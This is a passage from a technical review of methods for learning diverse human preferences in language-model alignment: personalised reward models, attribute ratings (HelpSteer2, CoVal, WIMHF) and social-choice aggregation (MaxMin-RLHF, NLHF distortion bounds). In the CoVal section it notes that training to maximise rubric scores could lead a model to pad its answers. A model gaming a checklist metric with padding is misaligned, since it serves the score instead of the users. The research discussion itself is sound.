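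PReF also makes training more stable by taking the starting values for the features and weights from patterns in the annotators' choices. It arranges the choices in a grid, with a row for each annotator and a column for each pair, and uses singular value decomposition to find the few patterns that best reproduce the grid. The method needs many annotators to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants did not do, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate 50 judgements per prompt. Community Alignment's shared prompts would be a natural place to try the method with people.

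PReF chooses each question for a new person based on their previous answers. It finds the direction in which the person's weights are most uncertain and generates two responses that differ in that direction. For example, a comparison with Δ = (2, −2) gives information about the difference between the two weights but not about their sum, so a pair with Δ = (1, 1) would then be more informative than another like the first. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

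Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs so that the method could learn their weights, then compared 15 personalised responses with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. They preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. This result is encouraging, especially because the features came entirely from simulated people. The study did not include responses tailored to somebody else's weights, so some of the gain may have come from changes that most people would like.

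### Ideal points and user embeddings

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe a person by an ideal point instead of weights on features. The closer a response is to that point, the more the person likes it:

r_h(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_h)‖²

The function f places responses and ideal points in a shared space, and a_h is the person's ideal point before f is applied. Suppose the only dimension is length in hundreds of words, and someone's ideal is 3. Responses of 100, 300 and 600 words then have rewards of −4, 0 and −9. With a single weight on length, only the longest or the shortest response could have the highest reward.

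This approach is closer to reward features than it looks. Expanding the square in this example gives −(length − 3)² = 6 × length − length² − 9. The −9 cancels when two responses are compared, so a model that uses length and squared length as features, with weights of 6 and −1, would make identical predictions. Bose and colleagues also note that a second version of PAL, which lets the ideal depend on the prompt, is a special case of their own formula.

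PAL models each person's ideal point as a weighted average of a few prototypes learned from everyone's data. For a new person, it has to learn only one weight per prototype, but it may represent them poorly if their tastes lie outside the range of the prototypes.

In the main language test, PAL reached 91.6% accuracy on unseen annotators with ten comparisons from each. The data were Reddit summaries relabelled by length, so that a majority of annotators always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. Ten comparisons should be plenty to tell which group an annotator belongs to, so the result is little evidence of how well PAL would learn subtler preferences.

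The competing method in that test, a version of P-RLHF, scored 55.3%. Li, Lipton and Liu (2024) developed P-RLHF in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. It learns a list of numbers for each person, called a user embedding, and feeds it into a reward model or language model along with the text. The model can combine the embedding with the text in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. However, a new person gets a generic embedding, so P-RLHF did not use the ten comparisons and did about as well as ordinary DPO. On seen annotators it scored 91.0%, close to PAL's 92.8%. PAL's large lead on unseen annotators therefore mostly shows the value of an adaptation set.

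Li, Lipton and Liu also prove that when a majority and a minority disagree, a pooled model's prediction is further from the minority's preference than from the majority's, and that the error for the minority grows with the majority's share of annotators. If the first group in the earlier 90/10 example made up 80% of annotators, the pooled prediction would be off by 16 percentage points for that group and 64 for the other. If it made up 90%, the errors would be 8 and 72 points.

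### Starting weights and unlabelled responses

The poor results from five or fewer comparisons suggest that the starting weights matter. Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling learns these weights. For each annotator in the training data, it begins with a shared set of weights, takes one step towards fitting 10% of that person's comparisons, and measures the loss on the other 90%. It then adjusts the starting weights and the features to reduce that loss. Training therefore resembles how the model is used for a new person, when it has to predict their preferences after fitting a few of their comparisons.

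Meta Reward Modeling scored 65.3% on PRISM with a newer base reward model and 64.9% with an older one. A pooled model, which appears to have used the older base, scored 64.4%. The learned starting point for each person's weights still matters within this design, since fitting each person's weights independently gave 63.1%.

The method also gives more influence to people whose comparisons it predicts badly. It multiplies each person's loss L by σ((L − τ) / 0.5), where τ is the median loss in the current batch. Someone whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a multiplier of 0.73, and someone 0.5 below it gets 0.27. This could protect people with unusual preferences, but people who answer carelessly will also have high losses and so gain influence.

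Average accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of unseen annotators rose only slightly, from 37.2% to 37.9%. These figures are uncertain because PRISM has few test comparisons per person, so some people will fall in the bottom tenth by chance.

PerSPL, published in October 2026, tries to make up for scarce comparisons by also training on responses that nobody has judged. It uses LoRe's form of reward model and predicts whether each person would like each unlabelled response. It then trains on the confident predictions together with the real comparisons.

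To do this, PerSPL needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which same-prompt comparisons do not provide. For example, the model might score the chosen and rejected responses 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The rejected response to the first prompt would then score far above the chosen response to the second. PerSPL therefore penalises the square of each pair's average score, which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. It then fits a separate curve for each person that converts a response's score into the chance that the person would choose it.

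On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, PerSPL scored 81.0% on unseen annotators, compared with 78.4% for LoRe and 78.1% for a pooled model. The annotators were real people, but there were only 19 of them, with 12 labelled comparisons each, and the scores varied by more than two points between runs.

The unlabelled responses seem to account for only part of PerSPL's improvement over LoRe. In the Reddit test with 100 comparisons per seen annotator, PerSPL scored 70.1% on unseen annotators and LoRe scored 68.4%. PerSPL still scored 69.7% when trained on the labelled comparisons alone, without the penalty on average scores, so most of its lead in that test came from other differences in training. Across the four Reddit and HelpSteer2 settings, the full method beat the labelled-only version by 0.1 to 0.7 points on unseen annotators and 0.6 to 1.9 points on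 seen ones.

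## HelpSteer2, CoVal and WIMHF, three ways to separate the criteria in a judgement

A model with learned reward features can predict what annotator 017 will choose without anyone knowing what the features stand for. A developer who wants to know why people prefer a response, or to change just one thing the model learns from their choices, needs named criteria. A single choice doesn't show which criteria decided it. If annotator 017 picks a reply that is warmer, shorter and more accurate than the other, any of the three could be the reason.

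The names of the criteria can come from three places. The designer of a dataset can fix a list of criteria and have annotators rate every response on all of them. Researchers can also ask people to state what they want, or search a large number of choices for what the preferred responses have in common.

### Rating five fixed attributes

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, took the first approach. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Quality checks removed about half of all the ratings, and with them many of the annotators' disagreements.

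| Attribute | Agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) | Correlation with helpfulness | Weight in the combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0 |

Agreement on coherence may be low partly because almost every response was coherent. The average score was 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little difference between responses for annotators to agree on.

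The reward model outputs five numbers for each response, and training minimises the squared difference between these and the annotators' scores. To rank responses, Wang and colleagues then add them up:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose responses A and B both score 4 for coherence, but A scores 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness, while B scores 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness. A's reward is 6.95 and B's is 6.80, so A ranks first even though annotators found B more helpful.

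The researchers chose these weights because they best separated better responses from worse ones on RewardBench prompts, and the same weights apply to everyone. Verbosity gets no weight, although length was the most common apparent cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. Personal weights could fix that, but they can't add a criterion that the designer left out. HelpSteer2 has no rating for warmth, so an annotator who values it can only express this through another attribute, such as helpfulness.

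### Ratings compared with choices

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the follow-up described earlier, annotators rated both responses and then chose between them. Wang and colleagues found that the choice, including its strength, had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Some of this correlation may come from annotators trying to be consistent with the ratings they had just given. Even when two responses had equal helpfulness scores, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Choices can therefore reflect differences that are too small to show on a five-point scale, or that have little to do with helpfulness.

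The best reward model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best one trained only on choices did about as well, at 92.7. Training on ratings and then on choices gave 93.7, which suggests that each kind of data contains some information the other lacks.

The model that scored 93.0 on RewardBench learned only the helpfulness ratings. A model that learned all five attributes scored 92.4, so the extra ratings did not make it better at picking the preferred response. Developers can still use them to see that a response scored well for accuracy and badly for length, but RewardBench doesn't measure this.

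### Asking people what they want

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, let participants write their own criteria. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 synthetic prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They ranked four responses to each prompt, then rated six ready-made criteria, called rubric items, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own items.

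After the researchers removed unclear and irrelevant material, 986 prompts and about 15,000 items remained. Items for the same prompt often conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one item is that the answer should contain no moral or religious commentary, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both. The researchers also used a language model and human review to produce a shorter version, CoVal-core, with up to four highly rated and compatible items per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

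In the full version, each item that a response satisfies contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and the score is the total divided by the highest total possible. Suppose 16 people give "cite evidence" an average of 6 and "take a side" an average of −4. One participant also writes "explain the history" and rates it 10. Since the fourth root of 16 is 2, the three items are worth 12, −8 and 10, and the highest possible total is 22. A response that cites evidence and takes a side scores 4/22, or 18%. One that cites evidence and explains the history scores 100%. CoVal-core simply uses the share of items that the response satisfies.

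The example shows two weaknesses of the full version's rule. Participants did not see each other's items, so only the person who wrote an item rated it, and people probably rate their own ideas highly. One person's suggestion therefore counts almost as much as the view of 16 people. Averaging also hides conflict, as pooling does with choices. If eight people rate "take a side" at 8 and eight rate it at −8, the item contributes nothing. However, the full dataset lets researchers recalculate the scores for different groups.

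### How well the rubrics predict rankings

A separate test used 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. They ranked three responses to each prompt: the original favourite, a version rewritten by a language model to satisfy more rubric items, and a version rewritten by the same model to be more helpful, without seeing the rubric. The response with the higher CoVal score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons among both returning and new participants.

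The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on 75% of pairs for the full version and 76% for CoVal-core. The two results are compatible. If 70% of people agree with the crowd on each pair, a score that matches the crowd 75% of the time will match an individual 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). The scores use no personal weights, so they can't predict who will disagree with the crowd.

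On the original four responses, the full version's scores matched the crowd on only 61% of pairs, and CoVal-core's on 58%, even though participants had seen those responses before writing their items. The later test was probably easier because it included a response written to satisfy the rubric. That test shows that people tend to like answers that add what the crowd asked for, but it doesn't show that the rubric explains most of their preferences between ordinary answers.

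Hitzig and colleagues also scored five models from the GPT-5 family. The "thinking" versions, which reason before answering, scored higher than the chat versions. The lowest score went to an internal model that complies more often with harmful requests. Because the score is a sum of items, the researchers could trace differences in score to specific items. When a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, GPT-5-Chat missed two of the four core items. Unlike GPT-5-Thinking, it did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love or provide enough conversation starters and a script.

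The thinking model's answer was also much longer. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy items on a checklist, so length may account for part of the gap between the models' scores. The researchers warn that training a model to maximise these scores could encourage padding.

### Finding criteria in existing choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for criteria in comparisons that people have already made. Their method, WIMHF, has three steps:

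1. The method subtracts response B's embedding from response A's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns 32 features and rebuilds each difference from about four of them. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
2. A language model reads five pairs with large values of one feature and describes what separates the responses, such as "uses emojis". A second model then marks which response better fits the description in 300 other pairs. The method keeps the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with its values.
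3. A logistic regression estimates how the feature relates to people's choices.

The regression is

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. The researchers scale z to have a standard deviation of 1. With β = 0.5, an increase of one standard deviation raises a 50% chance of choosing A to 62%.

The first two steps don't use the annotators' choices, so a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying for annotation. In PRISM, responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, they differed more in content and values, as its designers intended.

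Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets: PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, LMArena (Chatbot Arena), PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 preference mixture, and Reddit comments compared by upvotes. They left out questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. WIMHF therefore has little chance of finding correctness, the attribute that gets the most weight in HelpSteer2.

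These are some of the features it found, with the change in a response's predicted win rate after allowing for length:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps rather than advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
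| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

People preferred direct answers and structured formatting across the datasets, but many other preferences conflicted. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Merging these datasets therefore creates hidden context.

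Named features also let a developer overrule the annotators on one point. On LMArena, WIMHF reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons in which one response most clearly refused a request. The request was often toxic, and the other response often complied. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on a safety test, below the 25% expected by chance, so those labels had taught it to prefer unsafe answers. A model trained on the relabelled data scored 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere.

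On average, the features achieved only about two-thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. The share was 93% on LMArena but 30% on HH-RLHF.

Community Alignment includes annotator IDs, so it is possible to estimate how much each feature's effect varies between people. Annotators differed most, by far, in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each annotator a personal weight on this feature alone, fitted to up to 16 of their conversations, raised AUROC by as much as 1.1 points. The gain is small, but a developer can personalise formatting this way without also personalising politics.

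### Principal components and proposed features

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses differ. Each of the top 100 directions becomes a separate reward model. For a new user, direction i gets a weight proportional to exp(−L_i), where L_i is its average loss on the user's adaptation set. If there were only two directions, with losses of 0.4 and 0.9, their weights would be 62% and 38%.

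As with Kalra and colleagues' method for anonymous data, the directions mostly describe how responses vary, so the adaptation set has to show which variations a person likes.

The researchers tested the method on criteria such as humour and scientific rigour, using five comparisons to adapt to each. With a small base model, the method's pairwise accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for a single reward model. But reweighting 100 random directions gave 84.8%, so most of that improvement came from having many directions to reweight, regardless of which directions they were. With a larger base model, the method scored 93.1%, the single model 84.4% and the better set of random directions 87.5%.

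Luo and colleagues describe their directions as interpretable because different ones did best on different criteria. But they picked the best of 100 directions using the same test examples they used to score them, which inflates the results. One direction also did best on both humour and user-friendliness. They did not inspect the directions by hand to see what they represent.

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) names its features first. GPT-4o reads a short questionnaire, including all the possible responses but none of the users' choices, and proposes 20 features. A smaller language model then scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. The final score is an average weighted by the model's probabilities, so a 40% probability of a 3 and a 60% probability of a 4 give 3.6. The method then uses each user's choices to fit that user's weight for each feature.

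On 100 questions with four possible answers each, the method learned from 50 of a user's choices and picked the right answer to new questions 75.3% of the time. A reward model fully fine-tuned on the same choices reached 72.0%, and chance is 25%. On a fantasy role-playing questionnaire with three options, the method scored 69.4% and the reward model 63.9%.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-4o wrote the responses, proposed the features and made all the simulated users' choices. The eight users in the first test differed only in expertise, detail and tone, which a language model can easily name. Real people may choose for reasons that GPT-4o would not propose.

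### When two criteria occur together

Suppose that in every pair the warmer reply is also the shorter one, by the same amount d. If an annotator gives warmth a weight of w₁ and brevity a weight of w₂, the warmer reply leads by (w₁ + w₂)d, so choices reveal only the sum of the weights. Three annotators with different reasons would look identical:

| Weights on warmth and brevity | Chooses warm and short over cold and long | Chooses warm and long over cold and short |
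|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 and 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 and 2 | 88% | 12% |

If all the data are like the first column, no algorithm can predict the second. When two criteria usually but not always occur together, their weights are identifiable but hard to estimate. If the criteria have correlation r, estimating a weight takes roughly 1/(1 − r²) times as many comparisons as it would if they were uncorrelated, for the same precision. Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.943, so estimating either weight takes about nine times as many comparisons.

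Even if warmth and brevity vary independently, a model can rotate the axes, which means mixing the two into new features without changing any prediction, as PReF can. For example, an annotator with weights of 2 and 1 has the reward

2 × warmth + 1 × brevity = 1.5 × (warmth + brevity) + 0.5 × (warmth − brevity)

A model could therefore use "warmth plus brevity" and "warmth minus brevity" as its features.

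HelpSteer2, CoVal and FaST avoid rotation because their axes are named in advance. Principal component analysis picks directions that are at right angles and capture the most variation, but people's criteria need not have either property. WIMHF relies on sparsity, using an autoencoder limited to a few features per pair. This limit favours the original axes, since a pair that differs only in warmth needs one feature on those axes and two on the rotated ones. In Movva and colleagues' tests, an average of 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features had descriptions that passed the check, compared with 4.9 of 32 principal components. However, a feature can be easy to describe without being one that annotators care about.

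Sparsity cannot separate two criteria that always occur together, because a single feature can represent both. WIMHF's regression also estimates one feature at a time and controls only for length, so a feature's estimated effect can include the effects of other features that occur with it. The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment is probably an example. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the comparisons, they found sustainability advice in answers to people who wanted an outfit for a formal event or help building a website, so the annotators may have disliked its irrelevance. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

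Named ratings don't fully solve the problem either. HelpSteer2's annotators could have given an accurate but useless answer 4 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness, but the two scores almost always rose and fell together. Accuracy may have determined how helpful an answer was, or a good overall impression may have raised both scores. Because the scores are so similar, their weights hardly matter on similar data. Swapping the weights on helpfulness and correctness would give a combined score for the two that correlates at 0.999 with the original. The difference would appear only on new responses that are accurate but unhelpful, or the reverse.

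The most direct way to separate the criteria is to create responses that don't combine them, such as a long, warm reply and a short, cold one. Another is to ask people about the criteria. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking which features of an example people prefer as well as which example they choose. CoVal's rubric items can also distinguish warmth from brevity when every response combines them, provided that people know their own reasons.

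### Whether stated and inferred criteria agree

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF did not use these explanations to find its features. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of the explanations with the features. It found that 60.4% mentioned at least one of the four features on which the two responses differed most, while 33.3% mentioned at least one of four random features on which the responses did not differ.

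The overlap is well above chance, but the test is lenient. A match counts regardless of direction, so an annotator who praised a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The matching feature also doesn't need to have helped predict that person's choice. People mention things that differ between two responses, so some overlap would occur even if their explanations poorly reflected their reasons.

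HelpSteer2-Preference reports a less encouraging result. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write out the annotators' reasons before naming the better response, and another to name only the better response. The first scored 88.1 on RewardBench and the second scored 90.0. The written reasons may have been incomplete, or the dataset of fewer than 7,000 comparisons may have been too small for a model to learn from them.

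Neither result shows whether people who say they value brevity choose brief responses. CoVal could test this better because the same people ranked responses and rated criteria. Researchers could fit weights to each person's rankings and compare those weights with the person's ratings. They would first have to match similar criteria across prompts, since four ranked responses to one prompt are far too few to estimate anyone's weights.

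## MaxMin-RLHF and other ways to serve everyone with one model

Separating the criteria in a judgement helps to explain why people disagree, but a developer may still have to give everyone the same model. A public information service, for instance, may know nothing about its users. The developer has to decide whose preferences the model follows when they conflict. The developer could maximise the average reward, protect the group the model serves worst, or give each view a share of the answers in proportion to its support.

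### What a single reward cannot represent

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove how badly one reward must fit a distinctive group. Let η be the group's share of annotators and ε the difference between its choice probabilities and everyone else's. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, the distance between the pooled weights and the group's own weights is at least

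ε(1 − η) / 4D

where D is an upper limit on the size of a response's features. In the earlier 90/10 example, ε(1 − η) is exactly how far the pooled model's prediction misses each group's true probability.

A second theorem extends this to the finished language model. It shows that the reward a group loses by using the pooled model instead of one trained for that group alone also grows with ε(1 − η). Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. However, if two groups want opposite things, any single model will fall short of a tailored one for at least one of them. The theorem therefore supports personalisation as much as it supports a better way to train one model.

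### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts annotators into groups with a version of EM that gives each person one group instead of a probability for each. The method then trains the language model by repeating two steps:

1. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current model.
2. Adjust the model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

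MaxMin-RLHF needs annotator IDs, and the developer must choose the number of groups. It also needs a common zero for the groups' rewards, which comparisons don't supply. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted comparisons unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off. The average rule avoids this problem because the constant raises every policy's average equally. Both rules depend on the scale of each group's rewards.

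In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This is an easy case because neither group minded what the other wanted.

The larger tests used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Each of three datasets had two groups with different preferences, with 30 training annotators per group. The sorting step put every annotator in the right group by its fourth round. On the first dataset, a reward model trained on both groups' data had a pairwise accuracy of 66.8% for the first group and 70.4% for the second when the groups were the same size. When the first group had ten times as many annotators, accuracy was 71.6% for the first group and 42.0% for the second.

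GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows how often each trained model won by each group's standards:

| Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 10:1 in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Dataset 1, B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Dataset 2, A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Dataset 2, B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
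| Dataset 3, A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Dataset 3, B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the unbalanced pooled models by 10 to 15 points for the minority. But it appears to have learned from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and its average lead there is only 2.9 points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The tests clearly show that unbalanced data hurt the minority, but they are weak evidence that the worst-off objective works better than balancing the data.

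### The average or the worst off

Suppose 70% of users like warm replies and 30% like brisk ones. A developer can choose between three policies, with these rewards out of 10:

| Policy | Majority | Minority | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 |
| Always brisk | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 2 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

The average rule picks the warm policy and the worst-off rule picks the balanced one. A proportional rule would reply warmly 70% of the time and briskly 30% of the time, which gives the majority 6.9, the minority 3.4 and an average of 5.85.

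A well-known argument for the average is the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) appeal to in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. The theorem shows that if society chooses consistently between uncertain outcomes, in the sense of expected-utility theory, and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then it must be maximising a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so equal weights need a separate argument.

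The worst-off rule breaks the consistency condition. If the balanced policy were unavailable, tossing a coin between warm and brisk would give the groups 5.5 and 5 on average, so the rule would prefer the coin toss to choosing either policy outright. Someone maximising expected utility would never strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes. A defender of the rule can reply that the coin toss is fairer because it gives both groups a chance, and that this is a reason to reject the condition.

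Chakraborty and colleagues defend their rule with the egalitarian principle that society should maximize the lowest utility. The rule stops a developer from offsetting a minority's losses with gains to a majority that is already well served. Critics usually object that it ignores how much the majority loses. If the warm policy gave the minority 5.9, 70% of users would still lose 3 points under the rule so that the others could gain 0.1.

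There are also intermediate rules. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine individual rewards r with the formula

combined reward = (1/α) log(average of exp(αr))

This becomes the average reward as α approaches zero and the lowest reward as α falls towards minus infinity. With α = −0.05, the warm policy scores 6.25 and the balanced one 6. With α = −0.1, the warm policy scores 5.87, which is lower than the balanced policy's score.

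Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest maximising the average while limiting how much any person or group may lose. If both groups must get at least 3 in the example, the best choice is to use the warm policy 60% of the time and the balanced one 40%, which gives an average of 6.36. Setting the minimum as high as possible gives the worst-off rule again. A minimum may be easier for a developer to explain than a value of α.

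Developers face the same choice when they decide whose preferences to spend the labelling budget on. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a dataset in which an AI model predicts most people's choices and human labels replace some of the predictions. They prove that maximising average label quality can leave one group badly represented even when the budget could meet every group's needs.

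### How far a method can fall below the best average

Siththaranjan and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues showed that a developer who decides to maximize average utility still can't infer it from pooled choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss with distortion, a quantity from voting theory. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where that ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that some population could get only half the average utility that was possible.

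They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that a person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. At β = 4.6, someone comparing a response worth 1 with a response worth 0 chooses the worse one 1% of the time.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose about 19% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. At β = 4.6, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every pair splits about 50–50. Response a has 2.3 times the average utility of any other response, but nothing in the data identifies it. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

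(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is 2.34 at β = 4.6.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons, mixing responses if necessary, and does so without fitting scores. In the earlier example where 55% of annotators rank a, b, c and 45% rank b, c, a, NLHF picks a, which beats each of the others 55% of the time, while a pooled reward model ranks b first.

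The proof is short. The NLHF policy must win at least half its comparisons against the policy with the best average utility. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve with straight lines, which turns this fact about win rates into one about utilities:

¼ × (NLHF's average) ≥ ℓ × (best average), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β

At β = 4.6, ℓ is 0.107, so NLHF always delivers at least 43% of the best average. RLHF has weaker guarantees:

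| Setting | NLHF's distortion at β = 4.6 | RLHF's distortion |
|---|---|---|
| The model may move any distance from its starting point | 2.34 | Above 2.34 and at most 5.5 at β = 4.6 |
| A limit on that distance | 2.34 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| The same limit, and pairs whose two responses are not drawn independently | 2.34 | No upper limit, whatever β is |

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model can give. Suppose almost every comparison involves response c, but the starting model almost never produces c and training can't move it far enough to change that, so it can only choose between a and b. At β = 4.6, let 96% of people value a at 0.22, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 4% value b at 1 and the other two at 0. Response b then beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c 4.6% of the time, so the pooled reward model ranks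 b above a. RLHF moves nearly all the model's answers to b, although a has about five times b's average utility.

Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the starting model itself. Oko and colleagues defend RLHF in a 2026 reply whose title calls it "a decent utilitarian aligner". The worst cases above are mathematically proven, so a more favorable result has to rely on assumptions that exclude them or on a different measure of performance. The obvious case to exclude is a mismatch between the compared responses and the model's own, which developers can avoid by collecting new comparisons of their current model's responses.

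Both methods' guarantees also assume that everyone has the same β and that one unit of utility means the same for everyone. NLHF's guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their mistakes then reveal less about the strength of their preferences.

### A guarantee for every group

A model can do well on average across the population and still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends NLHF's guarantee to every group on a list that the developer fixes in advance. The groups can overlap, so one user might count as a beginner, a parent and a French speaker. Training a separate model for every combination of K groups could take 2^K models. The paper's method, GLHF, learns one policy that takes group membership as an input.

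GLHF is therefore one system that can give different groups different answers. If half of users value only response a and half value only b, any fixed policy has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that conditions on group membership can reach 1. When membership doesn't help predict preferences, the limit from Gölz and colleagues still applies. The guarantee is better for groups whose members agree. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the model is allowed to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

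In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, each person contributed one simulated comparison. The worst-served group got about 93% of its best achievable utility under GLHF (an average distortion of 1.08) and about 78% under NLHF (1.28). The mathematical guarantee needs far more data. With four responses, ten groups, a smallest group of 10% of users and a million comparisons, the guarantee still doesn't rule out another policy winning by 15 percentage points within that smallest group. Both the test and the guarantee cover a single prompt.

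### Reward models that vote in proportion

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward models and require the split among them to match the split among people. The models have weights that add up to 1. For a pair of responses A and B, let p be the share of people who prefer A and q the total weight of the models that score A higher. The set of models is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (q − p)² over prompts and pairs is at most ε. For example, a pair with q = 0.7 and p = 0.6 has a squared error of 0.01.

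The main theorem shows that a set whose size is proportional to 1/ε is always enough. The reasoning resembles that of opinion polling. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, it would be at most 0.01, however large the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for one prompt, so Halpern and colleagues add reward models one at a time, training each on the errors the previous ones leave.

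Halpern and colleagues' method needs several annotators per pair but no annotator IDs. Without IDs, different populations can produce identical pairwise data, so the method can't recover the real groups. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching the share of people who like each response best, when there are three or more, would require richer data, such as rankings.

They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single model that always picks one side, and the gains levelled off at about six models. Such a single model is easy to beat. On a pair that splits 63–37, picking the majority side gives a squared error of 0.137, while a constant prediction of 50% gives 0.017. Comparing the set with an ordinary pooled model's predicted probabilities would have been a stricter test.

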